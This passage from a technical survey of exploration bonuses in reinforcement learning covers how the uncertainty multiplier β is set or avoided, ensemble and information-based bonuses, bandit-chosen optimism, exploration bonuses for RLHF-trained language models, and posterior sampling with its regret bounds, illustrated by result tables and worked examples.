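| RMAX | 3,090 ± 36 | 394 ± 0 |
| PSRL | 3,158 ± 31 | 377 ± 1 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 ± 0 |
| Posterior-variance bonus | 3,465 ± 20 to 50 | not reported |
| EUBRL | 3,473 ± 16 | 395 ± 0.04 |

On Chain, EUBRL's lead of 8 over the posterior-variance bonus is well within the standard errors. Ma and Lee give no standard error for BEB. If it is also between 20 and 50, EUBRL's lead of 43 over BEB is between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors of the difference, too small to rule out chance. BOKLE's 3,471 in the earlier experiment is practically the same as EUBRL's score. Chain scores distinguish methods with a tuned bonus from those without one, but they can't be used to rank the bonuses.

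Loop is deterministic, so standard errors are close to zero and even a one-point difference is statistically clear, though small. An agent that knew the task would earn 400, so EUBRL and RMAX both lose almost no reward while learning. Implementation can matter more than the choice of method, since BEB scored 386 here and 375 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. EUBRL scaled better than RMAX as loops were added and rewards became rarer.

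DeepSea is a harder test. At each step, the agent moves down one row of an N-by-N grid, going either left or right. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, but each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so immediate rewards favor moving left and random exploration may need exponentially many episodes. In the deterministic version, most methods succeeded, although PSRL did poorly on larger grids and BEB was slower. In the stochastic version, each move to the right fails with probability 1/N, so even a perfect policy reaches the treasure in only about 37% of episodes. The rewards in both bottom corners are also noisy. EUBRL needed fewer episodes than the other methods, and with a prior that encouraged more exploration it solved the task in every run. There were only 20 runs at each grid size, so this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at any one size.

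Ma and Lee designed LazyChain. The agent starts in the middle of a chain with N states on either side. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the left end gives N − 1, and reaching the right end gives 2N − 1. Going directly right yields a total reward of N, while going directly left yields 0, the same as standing still. In the stochastic version, moves go the wrong way with probability 0.2, which lowers the average total reward for heading right to about N/3. EUBRL solved both versions more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods, again over 20 runs. A tied prior, which assumes that actions work the same way in every state, reduced the number of steps further.

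Ma and Lee also replaced variance with mutual information, the amount by which the next observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the transition probabilities. On LazyChain, this version had the highest overall success rate but took slightly more steps, and Ma and Lee conclude that it explores more. The formulas suggest that this is because the agent keeps investigating rare outcomes that a variance bonus barely rewards. For a Dirichlet posterior with many observations, the variance is Σp(1 − p)/(1 + α₀), while mutual information is about (k − 1)/(2(1 + α₀)) for k possible next states. The two are equal when there are two equally likely outcomes, but with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, mutual information is about 25 times as large. Whether the extra exploration helps depends on whether the rare outcomes matter, and 20 runs on one task are not enough to determine that.

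None of these results came from a theoretical multiplier. Ma and Lee tuned each method's scaling factor separately and searched over eight strengths of the transition prior and seven of the reward prior. EUBRL worked best with a somewhat larger factor than BEB or the posterior-variance bonus, as one would expect if part of η only replaces the reward that mixing removes. On LazyChain, where the largest reward grows with the length of the chain, they had to increase η too.

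## β as a setting to be tuned or learned

Most people who use uncertainty bonuses with neural networks tune β empirically. Every formula for β so far assumes either that the agent's posterior is correct or that the unknown function's norm is below a known limit. Neither is safe to assume for a network with millions of weights. Its exact posterior can't feasibly be computed, so the agent uses a substitute for σ, whose size depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the length of training. β has to compensate for any error in this substitute, as it does for a misjudged noise level. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) decline to call their bonus a confidence interval because it is unclear whether the result is a valid upper bound.

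Unlike setting β by formula, tuning it requires training the agent repeatedly. Comparing twelve settings takes at least twelve training runs, which is acceptable in a simulator but often impossible on a real machine. Some researchers have therefore looked for rules that adjust β while the agent learns.

### A standard deviation from an ensemble

The usual substitute for σ is the standard deviation of the predictions of an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the same quantity. Their predictions are similar where there is plenty of data, because all the networks fit it, and differ elsewhere, because they still reflect the starting weights.

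Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, did this with ten Q-functions, which share their early layers and have separate output layers. The agent takes the action with the highest

mean of the ten values + λ × their standard deviation

Suppose an ensemble of five gives one action the values 1.00, 1.10, 0.90, 1.05 and 0.95, and another action 0.5, 1.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.8. The means are 1.00 and 0.90, and the standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.30. An agent that picks the action with the highest mean plus λ times the standard deviation switches to the second action once λ exceeds 0.43.

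Chen and colleagues derive the ensemble as an approximate posterior over the optimal Q-function, but the approximations are drastic. A few random networks replace the prior, a lower bound replaces the likelihood, and the one observed next state replaces an average over all possible next states. Each member then follows ordinary Q-learning. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the ten Q-functions spread out as much as a true posterior would.

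They used λ = 0.1 for every game. With a correct normal posterior, μ + 0.1σ would exceed the true value only 54% of the time, so it is hardly a confidence bound, and the bonus mostly decides between actions that are nearly tied. The agent with the bonus still had the highest score in 30 of 49 Atari games, compared with two earlier methods and an ensemble that chose actions by majority vote. In the five games with sparse rewards, where one would expect the bonus to help most, it showed no advantage over the majority vote, as each came first in two. With two runs per game, that comparison is weak evidence either way.

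When actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the agent cannot score every action. *SUNRISE* (2020) solves this with an ensemble of complete agents, each with its own policy and Q-function. Every policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the one with the highest mean Q-value plus λ standard deviations. *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on controlling dynamical systems with varying parameters, describes SUNRISE's two uses of the ensemble's disagreement. Disagreement raises an action's score when the agent chooses what to do, and it reduces a training example's weight during learning because the target value is then unreliable.

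### Making untried actions attractive

A table-based agent like that of Sorg and colleagues has a prior for every action, so an untried action has a large variance from the start. Deep reinforcement learning agents often lack this property. In random network distillation (RND), for example, the agent receives a reward bonus after each step, equal to its error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. It learns a value function from these bonuses, so the function can only reflect bonuses it has already received. Wahab and colleagues point out that such an agent learns to return to places where its prediction error was large, but has no particular reason to try something for the first time.

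Their method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), adds the bonus to the value instead of the reward. The agent acts by maximising

q(s, a) + c · b(s, a), where b(s, a) = max |f̂ᵢ(s, a) − fᵢ(s, a)|

The maximum is over an ensemble of k pairs of networks. In each pair, fᵢ is a fixed random network and f̂ᵢ is trained to match it. Before training, the two are unrelated, so their difference is rarely zero and every action starts with a bonus. The scale c corresponds to β, but b is the largest of the k prediction errors rather than a posterior standard deviation. This error should be large where the agent has little data.

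The simplest way to train f̂ᵢ would be to show it the correct output fᵢ(s, a) for each action the agent takes. The error would then vanish for a familiar action even if the action led somewhere unexplored. VBE makes fᵢ a value function instead. It invents the reward

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γ fᵢ(s′, a′)

and trains f̂ᵢ on it by the same method that trains q. The sum of these rewards telescopes. Take γ = 0.9 and an episode of two steps in which fᵢ is 0.5 at the first and 0.2 at the second. The invented rewards are 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 and 0.2, and their discounted sum is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, which is fᵢ at the first step. So the correct value function for rᵢ is fᵢ itself, and the bonus can shrink to zero.

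Because f̂ᵢ learns partly from its own estimate for the next state, errors at a state spread to the actions that lead to it. If the agent knows an action well but the action leads to a state where f̂ᵢ is off by 1, the error at the action settles at 0.9 until the agent explores that state. The bonus therefore reflects some of the uncertainty several steps ahead, although VBE, unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation, has no equation for how variances add up. On each step the agent updates q and one randomly chosen f̂ᵢ, which roughly doubles the computation.

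Wahab and colleagues also show how large c must be for an untried action to look as good as any action could be. Suppose the last layer of each network has n features of total length 1 and random normal weights of variance 1/n. Then each initial error is normal with variance 2/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ the score of a given action exceeds q_max if

c ≥ √(n/π) · (q_max + z/√n) / √(log(k/2) − log log(2/δ))

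where z is 1.96 for δ = 0.05. (Their printed statement omits the last square root, which the proof requires.) With n = 50, as in their small networks, and k = 20, this gives c = 5.1 for q_max = 1. In their River Swim task, where the reward can be 1 on every step and the discount is 0.99, q_max could be as high as 100, and the formula asks for a c of about 400. It gives no guarantee at all for ensembles of fewer than eight.

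### The sensitivity of VBE to its bonus scale

Wahab and colleagues tried scales of 1, 3 and 10 with ensemble sizes of 1, 2, 8 and 20, and picked the best combination for each task. River Swim gives a reward of 1 upstream and 0.005 downstream. Puddle World has noisy movements and large penalties on the way to the goal. Their version of Mountain Car gives a reward only when the car reaches the top of the hill, and Deepsea is a grid in which only an unbroken run of moves to the right reaches the treasure.

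| Task | Best ensemble size | Best c | Effect of a larger scale and ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Swim | 20 | 1 | better |
| Puddle World | 1 | 10 | worse |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 1 | worse |
| Deepsea | 20 | 1 | only 20 members worked on all grids (c = 1 throughout) |

The last column comes from a separate sensitivity study. Wahab and colleagues explain that River Swim requires aggressive exploration and that Puddle World and Mountain Car do not. They found a very similar pattern with linear functions instead of networks.

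The best settings complicate this account, because the task that benefits from more exploration had the smallest c and one that suffers from it had the largest. This is probably partly because the ensemble size acts as a second multiplier. The largest of 20 random errors is typically about three times as large as a single one. Each of the 20 members also receives only a twentieth of the updates, so the bonus lasts longer. The Puddle World agent starts with a bonus about three times that of the River Swim agent, but loses it much sooner. How long a bonus lasts may matter as much as its initial size, and c controls only the size. In three of the four tasks, the best c was the lowest value tested, so a smaller one might have done better.

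With these settings, VBE learned fastest and finished best on all four tasks, against RND, a related bonus called ACB, and two methods that add fixed random functions to their value estimates. The advantage was clearest in Deepsea without rewards, where only coverage counts. On a grid with 1,275 reachable states, VBE visited every state within 10,000 episodes, even with a single pair of networks. RND and ACB reached about 300 states quickly and then found few new ones. The version of VBE that trains f̂ᵢ directly on the correct outputs fell in between. These results support both parts of the design, the bonus for untried actions and the way errors travel backwards, although there were only five runs.

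On six Atari games, all methods used c = 10. VBE beat the ensemble method that follows one member per episode and roughly matched RND. Wahab and colleagues then tried c = 1 in a variant with larger networks. Of two hard games, this variant did exceptionally well in Gravitar but started well and then declined in Pitfall. They conclude that the role of the scale in these games needs more investigation. With three runs per game, a stronger conclusion would be hard to support.

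### Tuning the coefficient by a constraint

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, replace the choice of a coefficient with a demand about behaviour. Their starting point is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. It trains a policy to maximise value plus a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, and it adjusts the weight of that bonus automatically to keep the entropy above a target. MaxInfoRL adds a second bonus with its own weight α₂:

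I(s, a) = Σ log(1 + σⱼ²(s, a)/s²)

Here σⱼ is an ensemble's disagreement about the j-th component of the next state and reward, and s² is the noise variance. The quantity I is an upper bound on the information the step would yield about the environment. It depends on the ensemble variance σ² but is not proportional to it. When σ is small compared with the noise, I is close to σ²/s², and when σ is large, I grows only logarithmically, from 0.69 at σ = s to 4.6 at σ = 10s.

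For entropy, SAC has a rule of thumb for the target that suits most tasks. No such rule exists for information, because its scale depends on the learned model. MaxInfoRL therefore compares the policy with a copy of itself that changes more slowly, and requires the policy to gather at least as much information as the copy would. Gradient descent on the weight then gives

α₂ ← max(0, α₂ − η (I_policy − I_copy))

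where η is a step size and both terms are averages over each policy's own actions. If the current policy would gather 1.2 units and the copy 1.5, α₂ rises by 0.3η. If the policy gathers more than the copy, α₂ falls.

The rule adapts α₂ to the scale of the rewards, which a fixed coefficient can't do. But the target is relative to the copy, so if the policy's exploration declines gradually, the copy's does too, and the constraint has little effect. The rule therefore does more to prevent sudden drops in exploration than to guarantee any amount of it. The theory does not settle whether that is enough. Sukhija and colleagues prove that learning converges when the bonus stays fixed, and they prove sublinear regret only for a simpler variant in bandits.

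The experiments compare this rule with other ways of setting the weight, all built on SAC. One adds a normalised bonus with a fixed weight. Another tunes the weight so that the agent performs at least as well as one that maximises only the task reward. Two more explore for the first 25% of the run and then switch to the task. On ordinary control tasks, each alternative matched MaxInfoRL on some tasks and failed on others. The differences were clearer in versions of Pendulum, CartPole and a walking task that penalised large actions, where an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Plain SAC and both agents that used a weighted sum struggled. In the agent that tuned its weight, the weight quickly fell to zero and the agent became greedy. A rule that protects task reward can thus remove the bonus before it has had time to help.

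MaxInfoRL did best on these tasks. Sukhija and colleagues believe its version that learns from images achieved the highest returns of any model-free method on simulated humanoids. The curves are averages over five runs.

### Letting a bandit choose the optimism

In continuous control, many agents use the spread of an ensemble with the opposite sign. A policy trained to maximise an estimated Q-function finds the actions whose values the network has overestimated, and the errors then spread through the training targets. A common remedy, introduced with a method called TD3, is to train two Q-functions and believe the lower one. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one point on a scale. Their value estimate is

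mean of the two + β σ, with σ = |difference| / √2

If the two Q-functions give 10 and 12, the mean is 11 and σ is 1.41. Setting β = −1/√2 gives an estimate of 10, which is the same as taking the lower of the two values. With β = −1, the estimate is 9.6.

The TOP method chooses between β = −1 and β = 0 at the start of each episode and uses that value to train both the policy and the Q-functions. β = 0 counts as optimistic here because the mean tends to be too high. Neither setting adds a bonus for uncertainty, so TOP is better evidence about how to choose β automatically than about exploration bonuses. The two Q-functions each predict the whole distribution of returns, and TOP applies the formula to each quantile separately, which distinguishes randomness in the environment from disagreement between the networks.

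A bandit algorithm makes the choice. It keeps a weight w for each β and picks a value with probability p proportional to e^w. After the episode it updates only the weight of the β it used:

w ← w + η f / p

where f is the return of this episode minus the return of the last one. Dividing by p makes up for the fact that unlikely choices get fewer updates. If both weights are 0 and ηf = 0.1, the chosen weight rises to 0.2 and its probability from 50% to 55%. Had its probability been 10%, its weight would have risen by 1. The signal is noisy, since any β looks good in an episode that follows an unlucky one.

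Moskovitz and colleagues tested TOP on simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps. These are average returns:

| Task | TD3 | Return distributions only | Bandit only | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |

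The bandit helps on every task, with or without the return distributions. With β fixed instead, β = 0 was better on HalfCheetah and β = −1 on Hopper, and TOP matched the better choice on both. The best β therefore depends on the task, and the bandit found it without a separate search. It is less certain that changing β during training also helps. On Ant, the bandit's choices became more pessimistic for half the run and then more optimistic, but TOP was compared with fixed values on only two tasks and did not beat the better value on either.

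*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies two weaknesses in using a bandit to choose β. The bandit receives only one signal per episode, which limits it to a few candidate values, and a β that improves the next episode does not always make learning efficient. On Walker and Ant, moderate pessimism worked well, but the bandit failed to find it. The paper instead estimates the current bias of the value function after every training step and adjusts the penalty accordingly. This method did visibly better than the bandit when each controlled the same agent on three image-based tasks. It can adjust the penalty so often because the penalty is meant to remove bias, which can be estimated at each step. An exploration bonus helps only later, through data the agent would not otherwise have collected, so its success cannot be measured as quickly.

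### An uncertainty bonus for language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes responses of that kind more likely. In the online version, the model keeps producing new pairs as it learns, so it can't learn whether the judge would like an unusual response unless it writes one.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the model a bonus for comparisons unlike those it has already seen. They turn each response into a list of 512 numbers, φ, by averaging a frozen copy of the model's last hidden layer over the response and compressing the result with a fixed random projection. A pair of responses has the feature vector ψ = φ(y) − φ(y′), and the bonus is

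b = β √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

where the sum runs over past comparisons. Contours of equal bonus are ellipses, hence the name elliptical bonus.

The square root is a posterior standard deviation if the reward is linear in the features. Let the reward be θ·φ, with a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each component of θ. If the judge reported the difference in reward directly, with normal noise of variance 1, each comparison would add ψψᵀ to the precision of θ. The posterior covariance would be V⁻¹, and the reward difference for a new pair would have variance ψᵀV⁻¹ψ. In one dimension, with λ = 1 and every ψ equal to 1, V is n + 1 after n comparisons, so the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), as for the single arm of a bandit.

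The judge, however, only says which response is better. In the standard model, the probability of preferring y is g(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward difference. The answer is most informative when Δ is near zero, where the slope of g is ¼. If Δ is 5, the judge picks the better response 99.3% of the time and the slope is 0.0066. The answers then show which response is better, but very little about how much better. Every comparison still enters V at full weight, regardless of Δ.

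The theory makes up for it in β. Let S be the largest reward difference allowed and κ the slope of g at that difference. The theoretical multiplier is

β = (C/κ) · (√λ S + √(2 log(√(det V/det λI) / δ)))

with C an unspecified constant. The bracket is close to the fixed-function formula for GP-UCB, with S as the norm bound and the logarithm of the determinants as the information gain. The factor 1/κ is new and equals 2 + e^S + e^(−S), which is 5 for S = 1, 150 for S = 5 and 22,000 for S = 10. It is also pessimistic. Even if every comparison had the lowest slope, the usual normal approximation to the posterior would widen σ by at most 1/√κ, or 12 for S = 5. For S = 5, λ = 1, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, the formula gives a β of about 6,700.

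Zhang and colleagues instead set the multiplier to 0.02 divided by the median of √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) over past comparisons, so a typical pair always has a bonus of 0.02. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the multiplier grows to compensate. The bonus therefore reflects how unusual a comparison is relative to the others, but not how much the model has learned overall.

A bonus of 0.02 is also small for the place where it enters. The training objective adds a term for each stored response,

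α · g(τ log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b)

where π is the model in training, π_ref the model it started from, and τ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Since b does not depend on π, it affects training only by changing the slope of g, and at b = 0.02 this changes the weight of a response by at most 2%. For a pair ten times as uncertain as the median the limit is about 20%. The weight goes down, not up, for a response that the model already favours more than π_ref did. The rest of the term would be there without any uncertainty estimate.

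After three rounds of training, the method's results, in per cent, are nevertheless the best of the four compared. DPO trains on the comparisons without a bonus, and XPO and POPO are earlier methods that use a different type of bonus.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
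| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| Elliptical bonus | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The first three columns are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with reported variation of about 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the lead over POPO is small on the two win rates and clearer on AlpacaEval 2. The code results, which come from a different model and are scored with test cases, show a larger gain on easy and medium problems. The method also collected comparisons that covered the feature space more evenly.

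It is hard to tell how much of this the uncertainty estimate explains. Zhang and colleagues compared scales of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 and found 0.02 best, but did not test zero. Varying α, which multiplies the whole term, had a clear effect. The win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1% at √T, the value given by the theorem, 72.2% at a tenth of that value, and 72.4% at twice that value, which was no better than DPO.

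### Feedback bonuses that are not optimistic

Earlier bonuses for language models, including the one behind XPO, train the reward model to fit the comparisons while also making the best achievable objective as high as possible, without estimating uncertainty. The comparisons constrain the rewards, so rewards should rise where comparisons are missing, and the language model should then explore there.

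Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this does not work as stated. The objective is average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, the usual KL penalty. Its highest possible value for a prompt is

τ log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over responses from π_ref

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response raises this value by that constant. Reward differences stay the same, so neither the fit to the comparisons nor the best policy changes. This shift can therefore produce the entire bonus without favouring any response over another, and training with the bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. For several other penalties the result is worse, because the bonus favours responses that π_ref already gives often.

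Their experiments are consistent with this. Under the KL penalty, the bonus in its original form gave the same win rates as no bonus, 78.42% with a Mistral model and 73.11% with a Llama model. With the other penalties, it did slightly worse on average than no bonus.

Published methods based on this idea had nonetheless improved results, which Li and colleagues attribute to approximations in the methods' code. As implemented, XPO, for example, lowers the probability of responses sampled from π_ref, which pushes the model towards rarer ones. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) closes the loophole directly by requiring the average reward under the previous policy to be zero, so that a constant can no longer raise the bonus. The paper reports gains of 1.0 to 1.3% over the strongest alternatives on three reasoning benchmarks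 and describes the effect as an upper confidence bound.

Neither these bonuses nor the replacement that Li and colleagues propose is a posterior variance. Their definition of optimism requires a stronger push towards responses that π_ref produces less often. Rarity is a loose guide to uncertainty, since a string of random characters is also rare but its quality is not in doubt. Still, their bonus helps when good answers are rare. They trained models with and without it on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts, then allowed 16 attempts at each test problem. Average success on three tests was 56.9% without the bonus and between 61.9% and 62.8% with it, depending on the variant. The three variants used coefficients of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005, so a coefficient evidently has no meaning apart from the bonus it multiplies. Li and colleagues advise tuning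 the ratio of the bonus to the main training loss instead. In their tests, performance was stable while that ratio was between one in a million and one in a hundred.

For problems with a definite answer, the bonus can also be based on a simple count. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that a model gives fewer than 50 different final answers to a mathematics question on average, even over many attempts. They added a bonus of c/√N, capped at c, for an answer that the model had given N times. This count-based bonus still rewards the model for repeating an answer already found to be wrong, whereas a posterior variance would be zero once the answer had been checked.

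With the bonus, the model solved more of the training questions, but its results on test questions did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the repeated wrong answers were the cause. To fix this, they subtract a constant from the bonus. With c = 1 and a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times and a negative one from the fifth time on. This version of the bonus improved test results as well.

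## Doing without a multiplier: posterior samples and quantiles

An agent can use the posterior to choose its actions directly, without a bonus, so there is no β to set. In the two-arm example, arm A's true mean has a normal posterior with mean 0.60 and σ = 0.2, and arm B's has mean 0.40 and σ = 0.5. An agent that uses posterior sampling draws one number from each distribution and pulls the arm with the higher draw. It picks B about 36% of the time, which is also the posterior probability that B is the better arm. The agent explores less as the posteriors narrow. If the posterior means stay where they are, the probability of picking B falls to 24% once each arm has had 24 pulls, to 8% after 99 pulls each, and to about 4 in a million after 999 each.

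Each draw equals μ + zσ, where z is a standard normal random variable. Posterior sampling is therefore like the GP-UCB rule with a new random multiplier for each arm in each round. Half of these multipliers are negative, so a proof that the agent explores enough cannot rely on optimism in every round.

### One sampled model per episode

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Strens proposed in 2000, applies the idea to whole MDPs. In each episode, the agent does the following:

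1. It draws one complete MDP, with all its rewards and transition probabilities, from the posterior.
2. It computes the optimal policy for that MDP.
3. It follows this policy until the episode ends.
4. It updates the posterior with everything it observed.

Planning takes no more computation than solving one known MDP. The agent must keep the same sample for the whole episode. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, by Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, gives an example that shows why. An agent can walk along a chain, receiving a tiny negative reward per step, or leave it at any point. The reward at the far end is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and stays the same in every episode. If the sampled model has +1 at the end, the agent walks all the way, and otherwise it leaves at once, so it reaches the end within two episodes on average. An agent that drew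 a new model at every step would continue with probability ½ each time, and on a chain of 20 moves it would need about a million episodes to reach the end.

### A bound for every confidence width

The regret argument is simplest for a bandit. Let f(a) be the true mean of action a, a* the best action and a_t the agent's choice. Given the data so far, a* and a_t have the same probability distribution, because a* is the best action in the real world and a_t is the best action in a world drawn from the posterior. Now take any upper bound U(a) that depends only on the data, such as μ(a) + βσ(a). Its expected value is the same at a* as at a_t, so

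expected regret = E[U(a_t) − f(a_t)] + E[f(a*) − U(a*)]

With U = μ + βσ, the first term is β times the expected σ(a_t). The second is positive only if the bound fails at the best action, and it becomes negligible as β grows.

The equation holds for every β, although the agent doesn't use one. In the two-arm example, the agent's expected regret on the next pull is 0.20. Setting β = 2 in the proof gives a bound of 0.62, and β = 1 gives 0.36. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, conclude more generally that the regret of an upper-confidence algorithm depends on the confidence sets its designer picked, whereas the regret of posterior sampling depends on the best possible sets.

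Osband and Van Roy extend the argument to MDPs in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* They split the regret of an episode into two differences:

- the optimal value in the real MDP minus the optimal value in the sampled one
- the value of the agent's policy in the sampled MDP minus its value in the real one

Given the data, PSRL's sampled model and the true model have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The chosen policy's value can differ between the two models, but confidence intervals around the model limit this difference, which shrinks as data accumulate. If an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound f that holds with probability 1 − δ, and its proof follows this pattern, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most 2f + 2, with δ set to one over the number of steps. This is true even if the optimistic algorithm would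 take too long to run in practice.

As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, this Bayesian guarantee still allows for individual MDPs on which PSRL learns slowly.

### Extreme values everywhere at once

Osband and Van Roy also argue that optimistic methods explore too much because they assume the best about every state and action at once. In their example, each episode takes the agent to a random state, and half of the states give a reward of 1 and half give 0. There is only one action, so the agent only has to estimate the average reward, 0.5. With 100 states and 1,000 episodes, the agent sees each state about 10 times. Under a normal model with noise variance 1, σ for each state's reward is then 0.30. If the agent adds one σ to its estimate for every state, its estimate of the average is 0.30 too high. But errors in separate states are independent and mostly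 cancel, so the standard deviation of the average is only 0.03.

The excess is a factor of √100, and in general √S for S states. In Osband and Van Roy's geometric description, separate intervals for each quantity form a box, while the plausible combinations form an ellipse. The optimistic agent plans from a corner of the box, far outside the ellipse. Assuming the best at every step of an episode has a similar effect over time. A sampled model avoids the corners because it overestimates in some places and underestimates in others.

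An optimistic agent could search the ellipse instead. But for bandits with linear rewards, that search can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Osband and Van Roy suspect that the same is true for MDPs, and that any optimistic algorithm as data-efficient as PSRL would therefore take too long to run.

This has not held up as a general claim. UCBVI, which Osband co-developed and published the same year, plans by ordinary backward calculation and matches the lower bound on regret. It isn't the kind of algorithm they had in mind, though, because its optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single plausible MDP, as Goo and Hong (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. For the same reason, PSRL does not inherit UCBVI's guarantee.

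A narrower form of the claim has better support. *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2021) studies bandits in which each arm has its own state, which changes only when the agent pulls that arm. Ten arms with five states each make an MDP of nearly ten million states, but an agent that knows the arms' parameters can use Gittins indices to solve it one arm at a time. A posterior sample is also a bandit of this kind with known parameters, so the paper's version of PSRL takes time proportional to the number of arms. Optimism about transition probabilities breaks this structure, and the running time becomes exponential. A bonus on the reward alone, as in UCBVI, preserves the structure, but in the paper's experiments that method had the highest regret of the three compared, and PSRL had the lowest.

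### The chain experiments

Osband and Van Roy tested how learning time grows with the length of a chain. The chain has N states and episodes of N steps, and only a policy that goes right at every step earns anything on average. They compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that builds a separate confidence region for each state–action pair, and with Gaussian PSRL, which adds independent normal noise to the value of every state and action instead of drawing one coherent model. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds on chains of 2 to 100 states, for up to ten million episodes.

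Learning time was the number of episodes until average regret fell to 0.1. It grew almost exactly as the regret formulas for the three algorithms predict.

| Algorithm | Regret formula | Learning time grows like | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | N⁵ | 32 times longer |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | N⁴ | 16 times longer |
| PSRL | √(HSAT) | N³ | 8 times longer |

Both sampling methods learned the optimal policy with every seed at every length. The theory does not cover this result, because the chains were designed to be hard and are not typical draws from the agents' uniform prior.

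To test whether tuning β could have rescued the optimistic methods, Osband and Van Roy also shrank the confidence sets to as little as a hundredth of their original size. Smaller sets sometimes made learning faster, but learning time still grew with N at the same rate, and with the smallest sets some runs never found the solution. So a multiplier can correct the overall size of a bonus but not its shape. However, UCRL2 was a weak baseline, because its regret bound is well above UCBVI's.

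### A disputed proof and a later one

The formula √(HSAT) in the last row of the table was a conjecture. For PSRL with independent Dirichlet priors, Osband and Van Roy's theorem gives

10H √(SAT log(4SAT))

For 5 states, 2 actions and episodes of 20 steps, this bound takes about eight million steps to fall below the loss of an agent that earns nothing. It improves on earlier bounds for PSRL by having a factor of √S instead of S.

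Gast and colleagues believe the proof is wrong at the step that bounds errors in the sampled transition probabilities. That step is delicate because the agent computes the value of the next state from the same sampled model, so the errors in the probabilities and in the values are linked. If a sample overestimates the chance of reaching some state, it may also overestimate that state's value.

Goo and Hong found a way around the problem by comparing both models with the observed transition frequencies p̂. Let P and V be the true transition probabilities and optimal values, and P_k and V_k those of the sampled model. The error in one step is then

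(P_k − P)V_k = (P_k − p̂)V_k + (p̂ − P)V + (p̂ − P)(V_k − V)

In each of the first two terms on the right, the probabilities and values belong to the same model. For any one model, the values are fixed numbers, so ordinary bounds on averages apply. Only the bound on the last term still has an extra factor of √S, and that term contains the difference between the two value functions, which shrinks as the agent learns.

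The result is a Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes, plus a term of order S²AH², up to logarithms. It holds for unmodified PSRL and any prior, including priors that link rewards and transitions across the whole MDP. When the rules may change from step to step within an episode, no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, except in the logarithms and the second term. When the rules stay the same, as Osband and Van Roy assumed, √(SAH³K) equals their H√(SAT), so their rate no longer depends on the disputed proof. They conjectured a rate lower by another factor of √H.

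### Quantiles in place of bonuses

An agent can also stay optimistic by using a quantile of the posterior as its upper bound. The unknown quantity falls below the 97.7% quantile with probability 97.7%. For a normal posterior, this quantile equals μ + 2σ, so choosing it is the same as choosing β = 2. The 84.1% quantile corresponds to β = 1 and the 99.87% quantile to β = 3.

For other posteriors, the two rules differ. Suppose the prior for an action's success probability is uniform and the action succeeds in all 10 trials. The posterior mean is 0.917 and σ is 0.077, so μ + 2σ is 1.07, which is impossible for a probability. The 97.7% quantile is 0.998. If all 10 trials fail instead, μ + 2σ is 0.24 but the quantile is 0.29, because the posterior has a long upper tail.

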